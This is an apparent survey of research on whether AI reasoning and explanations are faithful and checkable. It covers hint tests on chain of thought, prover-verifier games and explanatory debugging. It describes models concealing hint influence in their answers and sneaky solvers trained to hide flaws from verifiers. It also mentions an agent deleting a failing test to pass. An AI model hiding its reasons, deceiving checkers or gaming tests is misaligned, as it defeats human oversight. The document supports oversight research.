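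Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for telltale keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but a gap this large means that an interface showing only the final answer will usually hide an influence that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

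These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the 2025 Anthropic study that popularised this set of hints, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Young's figure for R1 is 74.8%. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the two studies probably used different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. The choice of standard can greatly affect the result. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method accepted any trace with a matching phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% with the main method and 97.3% with the second. So in many traces the model mentioned the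 professor but presented the answer as its own conclusion.

Researchers also dispute whether omitting the hint makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the published version of the 2025 paper, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. When they applied other measures to traces that had failed the test, more than half passed in some models. The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models omit the hint because most sentences in a chain of thought help produce the answer, and mentioning the hint may not. On this view, the model often does reason its way to the answer, but the hint has nudged its reasoning.

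In Kulesza's terms, the hint test measures completeness about one planted factor. A trace can pass and still be full of false reasons, or fail because of a single omission. An evaluator should still care about the omission, because the hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't show that. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who found that small classifiers could predict hint use from a model's activations before the model wrote any reasoning, as accurately as a language model that read the entire trace.

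### Whether the explanation helps an observer predict

The hint test only works on models that follow hints, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, worry that better models will stop doing so. This hasn't fully happened, since *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that models as recent as GPT-5.5 still follow simple hints. It also found that the models that follow hints most often are not the ones that conceal them most. Still, a test that doesn't depend on misbehaviour would be useful.

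Mayne and colleagues use a prediction test. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess how the first will answer a slightly different question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases, because the difference between them isolates what the explanation added. Mayne and colleagues divide that difference by the largest improvement that was possible:

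$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions less accurate.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about medical cases, income, job turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. Hong and Roth also found that explanations help, in a similar test that covered one domain and used human users as well as model judges.

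Explanations sometimes made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues classed 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, as highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and explained that, when the numbers are equal, it avoids taking active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. On average, explanations improved prediction by only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

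To test whether an explanation has to describe the model that gave the answer in order to help, the researchers replaced it with one by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better, but only by 2 to 4 points of gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Self-explanations therefore contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit would remain without it. Most of what the predictor learned was probably how any competent model reasons about heart disease.

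Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got much less encouraging results from a closely related test. They started from odd things that models did in response to real user prompts. For example, Google's Gemma model explained a function called randomNum and got the range of its output wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent tried edits to the prompt and found that renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Predictors saw the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that translate a model's internal activations into words or labelled features, but none of the tools improved the predictions. Their output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that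 one led to the other. Training models to explain their own behaviour gave mixed results.

Part of the difference is that Mayne and colleagues tested models' own explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested the output of tools. The two papers also explained very different behaviour. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a fixed list of attributes, so an explanation that named the attributes the model had weighed gave most of the information needed for a good prediction. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was surprising, and their false claims were hypotheses that the investigating agent had selected as worth testing. Their main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was also stronger than the predictors Mayne and colleagues used and had the full transcript, which left less for an explanation to add. Surprising behaviour is also more relevant to evaluators, who most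 need an explanation when an agent does something they didn't expect.

Neither version of the test assesses mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay as informative if a model had a reason to hide something.

### Whether information passes through the reasoning

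Suppose a model reads a prompt $P$, writes reasoning $C$ and gives an answer $A$. If the reasoning is faithful, whatever in the prompt affects the answer should do so by way of the reasoning, along the path $P \to C \to A$. If the model is using a shortcut, information goes straight from $P$ to $A$ and the reasoning is a decoration. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this picture into three conditions:

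| Condition | Formally | What it would look like to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A \mid C)$ is low | The reasoning is so vague that a reader couldn't infer the answer |
| Completeness | $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | The prompt contains a hint that affected the answer and isn't in the reasoning |
| Necessity | Changing $C$ changes $A$ | The model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote |

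$H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning. $I(P; A \mid C)$ is how much also reading the prompt would reduce that uncertainty. Completeness here covers only information in the prompt, so it is narrower than in Kulesza's sense.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the reasoning to a separate model and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other conditions, they use gradients to calculate how strongly a tiny change to each word's internal representation would affect the answer, then add up the effects. If most of the total comes from words in the reasoning, the answer depends mainly on the reasoning. If much of it comes from the prompt, the model is probably taking a shortcut. They also tried blocking the answer's access to the prompt or the reasoning and measuring how much the model's probabilities for each answer changed.

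Jia and colleagues checked the measures against the hint test, using graduate-level science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The necessity measure that cuts off access to the reasoning wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher, so Jia and colleagues don't trust it on its own.

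This is thin support for the measures that passed. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure has an even chance of getting the order right, and the standard of comparison has all the problems of the hint test. The great attraction of the approach is that it needs no planted hint, so in principle one could apply it to any task. (Jia and colleagues also use it to guide training.)

A deeper gap is that none of the three conditions requires the reasoning to be true. The professor's hint might lead a model to write a fluent but invented argument for option B, and the model might then answer B because of that argument. A reader could infer the answer from the reasoning, the prompt would add no further information about it, and a different argument would have led to a different answer. The trace would therefore meet all three conditions, although the hint never appears in it. If hints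 usually work by influencing the reasoning, such cases will be common.

### How much each step changes the final answer

An evaluator who reads a long trace usually wants to know which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt together with all the reasoning so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model will end up at its original final answer if it continues from $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once step $a$ is in place. The advantage is therefore how much the step moved the model towards the answer that it eventually gave. (One can also define it with the correct answer as the target.)

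Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Du and colleagues estimate them by resampling. They cut the trace off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the original answer. An estimate from 50 samples can easily be off by 7 percentage points or more, and a trace may have hundreds of steps, so comparing each step only with its neighbour would produce many false alarms. They therefore look for lasting jumps, and count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 points.

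The main example is a geometry problem in which the model stops to check itself at several points. Two of these checks look almost the same to a reader but have different effects. In the earlier one, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again, which changes nothing. In the later one, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and it finds a wrong sign. This raises the probability of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

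The researchers then tested whether a judge could find the consequential steps by reading. Such steps are rare, about 2% of the total for the smallest model studied, so the researchers used a score designed for finding rare items, which rewards catching the right steps and penalises false alarms. Because the estimates are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.65. Of the language models used as judges without special training, the best reached about a ninth of the maximum achievable score on one set of maths problems and a sixth on another.

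Training helped, but mostly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. On problems similar to the training data, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces and no more than 0.10 on traces with a right answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in the right ones. Part of the difference may be because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

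No people took part, so a mathematician might do better than these judges, and the traces came from small models working on maths problems. But the result should still worry anyone who trains a process reward model on step-by-step labels, because an annotator can correctly mark a step as valid without knowing whether it made a difference.

However, an advantage of zero doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate from any starting point. Working out one part of it is logically necessary, but the model would have done that anyway, so writing it down doesn't change the odds. The method also needs about 5,000 continuations for a trace with 100 steps, which makes it practical for research but not for a product where a user is waiting to click "approve".

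### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of judge and behaviour, as with the professor hint and the randomNum error. Much of the rest seems to depend on whether the model needs its written reasoning.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026; a different Jia) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The corruption might be a 2 changed to a 7 in an easy maths problem, or a confident statement of the wrong answer in other tasks. If the model still gets the right answer, the corrupted text didn't determine it. With Gemma-2-9B, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on easy maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. On easy maths, the model nearly always continued as if the mistake weren't there.

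The kinds of corruption differed between these tasks, so the researchers also compared tasks with matched kinds. Changed numbers carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, and misleading text in only 6.5% on easy maths, which suggests that difficulty is the main cause. The pattern was weaker in a model that had learned from a reasoning-trained one, because it recovered from more of the errors. Human annotators also judged some wrong answers on the hard puzzles to be unrelated to the planted error, so the 40.9% figure may be too high. Du and colleagues found the same trend with a different method: almost every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, and fewer responses to easy problems did.

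Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer. The text could do this and still misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. Whether a monitor needs more than an effect on the answer depends on what the monitor is meant to catch.

A hint can make a hard question an easy task, because the model can take the answer from the prompt, and the harder the question, the more useful that shortcut is. This would explain why the 2025 Anthropic study seems to contradict all this. It found reasoning less faithful on harder questions, with acknowledgement of hints falling by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 relative to the easier set. Du and colleagues measured something similar in a small model's moral judgements about everyday conflicts. Adding a hint reduced the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%, because the answer was almost settled before the reasoning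 began.

How informative an agent's written reasoning is depends on the difficulty of the approach the agent takes, rather than the difficulty of the task. An agent that repairs an obscure bug will probably need to reason in writing to do so, and an evaluator can learn a good deal from reading that reasoning. If the agent deletes the failing test instead, it needs hardly any reasoning, so its trace may contain nothing about why it deleted the test.

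## Comprehensibility and ease of checking

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a result is right can sometimes do without a faithful account of how the agent reached it. For example, an evaluator can check a completed Sudoku grid without knowing whether the agent solved it or copied it. In such cases the evaluator needs checkability, which is the ability to tell right results from wrong ones by examining what the interface shows.

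### Reading, predicting and catching errors

People easily confuse an explanation's checkability with its comprehensibility, which is how easily the evaluator can follow it in the time available, and with how well it predicts the agent's behaviour.

A solution can be easy to follow and still contain a false step. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) includes a model's solution to a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of painting three rooms. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The model correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. A reader who follows the argument without redoing the division will approve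 it. Conversely, a computer-checked proof may run to thousands of lines that nobody wants to read, yet the checking program will catch any invalid step.

The paint solution also shows that a readable explanation may be useless for predicting behaviour, since it doesn't indicate how the model will handle the next problem. Running a full copy of the agent's network predicts its behaviour exactly, but nobody can read the network.

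An explanation can help people predict an agent without helping them catch its errors, and the reverse is also true. "This model picks whatever the professor favours" may be an excellent guide to the model's answers, but it doesn't help an evaluator who can't tell whether the professor is right. An evaluator can find any mistake in a completed Sudoku grid, but the grid gives little idea of how the agent will do on other puzzles. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, argue that research has measured prediction, while users have to decide whether to trust the answer in front of them.

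### Training for right answers alone

Rewarding a model only for right answers gives it no incentive to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains more generally that such a reward favours any text that helps produce the answer, whether or not the text is a valid derivation.

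Zhu and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary post-training. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly. Then they averaged the accuracy of raters who also saw the justification, giving each group equal weight, so a rater who approved every answer would score 0.5. During post-training of the open model Tulu 3.1, the model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose by 56 percentage points, while this score barely changed. One stage, which trains on preferences between answers, made errors harder to spot. Of the wrong answers that raters accepted without seeing a justification, the share they caught when they saw one fell from 72% to 60%.

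Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores. Language models gave the scores. Part of the pattern may be a selection effect, because a more accurate model gets only the harder problems wrong, and errors on those are harder to spot however well the model explains itself.

### Two conditions for a checkable solution

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues published in 2021, to keep solutions easy to check during training. A small model, the verifier, reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. It stands in for a person judging a model more capable than they are. A much larger model writes the solutions. Half the time it acts as a helpful solver, whose task is to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and half the time as a sneaky solver, whose task is to write incorrect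 solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right final answer to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The helpful solver $h$ is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold:

- **The verifier accepts right solutions.** For every problem, the helpful solver's solution is right and gets full marks: $c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
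- **The verifier rejects wrong solutions.** Whenever any solver $s$ from the same family of models gives a wrong answer, it gets no marks: if $c(x,s(x)) = 0$, then $v(x,s(x)) = 0$.

The paper calls these conditions completeness and soundness, terms that Kulesza and colleagues used for two properties of an explanation. Neither condition is worth much alone, because a verifier could avoid approving wrong solutions by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting right ones by accepting everything.

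Requiring an evaluator to reject wrong solutions is much stricter than requiring accuracy on ordinary mistakes, because wrong solutions include those a capable model has designed to deceive. An evaluator might catch 95% of accidental errors and still miss every deliberate one.

### Rewards and rounds

In each round of training, the verifier first trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, learning to score the correct one above the incorrect one. This training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the known answer instead of a person's preference determining which solution should score higher. The solver then trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier, on a separate half of the problems. In the sneaky role, the solver is instructed to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

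After each round, the researchers add the solver's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restart both models from their original weights. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a trick that fooled the verifier in one round no longer works in the next, so the sneaky solver has to find another.

The solver writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and its reward depends on how far each solution's score lies above the batch average:

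| Verifier's score | Final answer | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above average | Right | +2 | −2 |
| 2 points above average | Wrong | −2 | +2 |
| Average or below | Right or wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful solver gains nothing from a right answer that the verifier rates as unconvincing. It would even lose less with a wrong solution rated half a point above the average, for a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training worked better that way. They also tried a reward that puts correctness first, but they suspect that the two roles then drifted into different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

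Early sneaky solutions were often crude. One speculated at length about a lemonade seller's motives, and another stated that 5 times 9 is 36. Later ones, such as the solution to the paint problem, hid a single flaw in otherwise sound work, and the sneaky solver needed more and more training to find such solutions.

The researchers also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the solver's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the solver didn't become more robust, perhaps because a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

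### What the equilibrium theorem promises

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the two conditions for checkability hold exactly when the game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this version, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, knowing that both solvers will respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium when no player can then do better by changing strategy.

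If the verifier scored a wrong solution above zero, the sneaky solver would submit that solution, because it brings a higher reward than one scored at zero, and the verifier would lose by trusting it. A verifier that anticipates this will score every wrong solution at zero. Similarly, a helpful solver that gives a wrong answer could always get a higher reward by switching to a right one.

The theorem assumes that solvers can produce any solution to any problem, which no language model can do. It also assumes that a solution that fits the solver's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, which isn't true of the reward in the table. Even if both assumptions held, training neural networks might still not reach the equilibrium.

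The proof also assumes that the verifier can be perfect. A verifier that knew every answer would meet both conditions without reading the reasoning. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a weak verifier, let alone a hurried person, can check a strong solver's work. It also doesn't show that the steps of an accepted solution are valid, because "right" refers only to the final answer. The theorem establishes that the players can't settle into an outcome where the sneaky solver still fools the verifier, so the game has a sensible goal.

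### Tests on people with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether any of this helps people by asking 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use paper, a calculator or a chatbot. Half of the solutions from each model were wrong. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

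OpenAI reports that people took longer to check solutions from the model trained only for correctness than less optimised ones, and made nearly twice as many errors. The effect was greatest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking would be most useful. With the helpful solver, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as those of the model before training, although the solver had become much more accurate. The solver had learned to convince a small model, without human feedback during training, so what it learned carried over to human readers.

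The test covers only part of the definition, though. The wrong solutions in it were the helpful solver's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive. People judged sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. If the result is real, the training that produces a model that people can check easily also produces one that is better at fooling them. (They suggest using the sneaky solver's output to train models that find flaws.)

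For comparison, the pilot also included a solver with no assigned role whose only reward was the verifier's score, which is close to ordinary RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to exploit, but people judged the solutions no better in later rounds.

### The legibility tax

The helpful solver ended up less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original figures at about 60% accuracy for the helpful solver and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

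Some of the legibility tax may come from using one text both to work out the answer and to justify it to a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained one model for correctness and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite that model's solutions for a small verifier without changing the final answer, and a sneaky translator to argue for wrong answers.

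On grade-school maths, the original solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while ordinary prover–verifier training reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee concede that the solver trained this way could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. The models were also small and old. No people judged the translations, so it's unclear whether they were any easier for a person to check.

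The translator also shows that a checkable solution need not reveal how the model reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. By this measure 99.8% were faithful, but that is no evidence that the steps match. The same problem can arise when one model both solves the problem and writes the explanation. It could recall an answer from its training data and then write a valid derivation, which would prove the answer but hide the recall. This is harmless if the evaluator only wants the answer, but not if they want to know whether the model will solve a new problem or whether it is seeking reward.

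The other big restriction is that the method needs known correct answers, both to label the verifier's examples and to set the solver's reward. School maths has an answer key, but a research report or a web design doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write in an easily checked way about subjects without them. They trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

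### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model for reasoning that others can pick up and finish. Their method, REMUL, has a speaker write its reasoning and an answer $a$. Software cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each part to three listeners, which are models of similar size from different developers. Each listener continues to an answer of its own. The speaker earns a point for every match:

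$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer from cut $j$, and the bracket counts 1 if it equals the speaker's answer. The speaker can earn at most nine points. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the researchers add a separate stage that trains on correct answers while leaving the reasoning text out of the calculation.

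They tested the method on four sets of reasoning problems, including logic puzzles and murder mysteries. Averaged over the four, the results for one speaker, Qwen3-14B, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Admits a hint that changed its answer | Sensitivity to planted mistakes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 |
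| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 |
| Admitting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.67 |
| REMUL (listener reward, then correct answers) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 |

The listener reward alone made the reasoning more faithful by these measures but the answers less accurate. Training for correct answers did the opposite. Combining both in one reward left the model less accurate than the original and less likely to admit using hints, whereas REMUL's two stages improved both measures, by 1.8 and 2.5 points. The second speaker, Phi-4, gained 1.5 and 2.5 points. Training the model directly to admit using hints raised the hint measure by over 12 points but made its answers less sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning. This is a good reason not to rely on one test of faithfulness.

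These gains are small, and two of the four test sets had only 120 and 202 questions, so two points there is only a few answers. The variety of listeners seems to matter, because faithfulness improved less when the listeners were three copies of the speaker, and the gains mostly disappeared with a single listener picked at random.

Announcing the answer early would let every listener match it, but the speaker probably didn't do this. When the researchers forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning, it depended slightly more on the later steps than before.

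For an evaluator, a more serious problem is that the listeners don't check the reasoning. A wrong argument earns the full reward if it leads all three listeners to the same wrong answer, and the listeners aren't trained against a sneaky solver to resist such arguments. REMUL's reasoning was shorter and had fewer reversals, and an AI rater found it a little clearer (94.1 points against 93.2), but no person tried to find errors in it. Smooth reasoning that leads readers to the speaker's conclusion helps when the conclusion is right, but could raise the false approval rate when it is wrong.

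### Following a solution and catching its errors

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning that is easy to continue is also easy to check. They gave parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Traces from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last on this measure. But the overall link between a model's accuracy and its rank was weak, and traces from Kimi K2, the third most accurate model, ranked first.

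They then asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On competition maths, models whose traces were easy to continue also produced traces that were easier to judge. On logic questions from a law-school admissions test, the weak models raised fewer false alarms on such traces but caught no more of the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. A reader can recheck arithmetic on the page, but has to know some chemistry to spot a false claim about it.

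Fewer studies have tested people. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to contest maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so the justifications probably did no harm, but they didn't help either. These students had passed a maths test and could often work out the answer themselves. Among language-model raters that had to answer immediately, accuracy rose from 55% to 85% with a justification, so a justification may help mainly raters who could not have judged the answer alone.

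Changing how reasoning is displayed can help people check it, even when the reasoning stays the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people school maths solutions, most of them with a planted error. With plain text, people detected 73.5% of the errors and took about 65 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they detected 85.6% and took 58 seconds. Two other interactive formats, coloured step-by-step text and a program-like listing, fell in between. All three interactive formats also included a short summary of the problem's key figures, which may account for some of the improvement.

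This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that raters caught more errors when given new information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or an outside fact-check, but not when justifications were rewritten in another style. However, their raters were language models, which don't lose their place in a long block of text as people can. A better layout can help people find errors that are visible on the page, but not errors they could only catch with information the page lacks.

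Outside mathematics, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI answers against source documents. Some had only the full document, some also had passages a search tool had picked out, and some had an AI-written explanation. Both aids made people faster. The explanations also led them to rely more on the AI's answers, so they were worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but the full document may lead to more accurate judgements in complex ones.

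### Checking in small pieces

If a whole argument is too much to check at once, an evaluator can question parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is enough, allowing for mistakes by the person. Suppose that one check, done properly, lets a false claim pass with probability at most $q$, and that the person does it properly with probability at least $k$. If a claim has to pass $n$ such checks, then:

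$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \left[1 - k(1-q)\right]^n$$

More checks make false approval less likely, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail through human error. In one example, a person has to confirm the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so they could approve a false result up to 6.2% of the time. Freivalds' test needs far less arithmetic and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Running it five times, with each run done correctly about 99% of the time, lowers that limit to 3.3%, but a true result may then pass as little as 91.1% of the time. The human reliability figures are assumptions, not measurements.

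Freivalds' test works because each test is likely to reveal an error anywhere in the product. Most work lacks this property. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, an organiser who checks them in random order must check 95 to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but they left out the checks that their guarantees require. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones without changes. On a harder set of expert questions, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

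## Explanations that people can correct

An evaluator who spots a wrong reason in an explanation often can't correct it. They can reject the result, but the agent can't tell from that which reason was wrong. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose mail program sorts her messages into folders. When she moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into the "sports" folder, the program may learn to put messages about hockey there, or messages from Bob. If it showed her the words it relied on, she could tell it directly that "hockey" matters and Bob's name doesn't.

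In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions, and the person corrects the system by changing the explanation in the same display.

### Seven principles and a mail sorter

Kulesza and colleagues proposed seven principles for displaying explanations that people can correct, and built a prototype email program, EluciDebug, that follows them. The first three principles concern the explanation, and the other four concern the correction.

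| Principle | Reason for it | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | People pay less attention to explanations they don't trust | Shows the words and folder sizes that produced the prediction |
| Be complete | People understand a system better when they know everything it can use | Lists every word the classifier knows, including words missing from the current message |
| Don't overwhelm | People have to be able to follow the explanation | Starts with only 10 words |
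| Be actionable | People ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them | Lets users add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance |
| Be reversible | A correction can make the predictions worse | Offers unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | People stop giving feedback that seems to have no effect | Keeps a correction's influence constant as more messages arrive |
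| Show small changes | People learn how the system works from many small adjustments | Marks each rise or fall in confidence with an arrow |

These principles conflict. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the methods that followed EluciDebug and found no general method that satisfies all the principles. A complete list of the words a mail sorter uses could run to thousands, and nobody would read it. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this by simplifying the classifier instead of the explanation, so that the classifier uses only the 10 most informative words until the user adds more. In their earlier tests, raising the number to 50 had not improved accuracy.

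### How a dragged bar changes a prediction

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest ways to sort text. For each folder, it multiplies the folder's share of the labelled messages by the probability of finding each word of the new message in that folder. The folder with the largest product wins. The probability of word $w$ in folder $c$ is:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

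$F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labelled messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. $p_{wc}$ is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1, added so that a word that has never appeared in a folder doesn't reduce the product to zero. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug raises $p_{wc}$, as if the word had appeared in that folder more often.

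For example, suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and the classifier's 10 words appear 90 times in each. With one imaginary appearance per word, the denominator is 100. A new message contains "stanley" (hockey teams compete for the Stanley Cup) and "player":

| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| "stanley" | 3/100 | 2/100 |
| "player" | 6/100 | 12/100 |
| Product | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |

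The classifier gives hockey a probability of 43% and files the message under baseball. The user then drags the hockey bar for "stanley" until $p$ reaches 6. The word's probability in the hockey folder rises to 8/105, while that of "player" falls slightly to 6/105. Their product is now about 0.0044, so hockey's probability rises to 64% and the message moves to the correct folder. The change also applies to every other message that contains "stanley".

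If $p$ stayed at 6 while the user labelled hundreds more messages, the real counts would soon outweigh it. EluciDebug therefore rescales $p$ as the counts grow.

### Thirty minutes of labelling or editing

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave each of them 30 minutes to train a classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages as accurately as possible. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each topic, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

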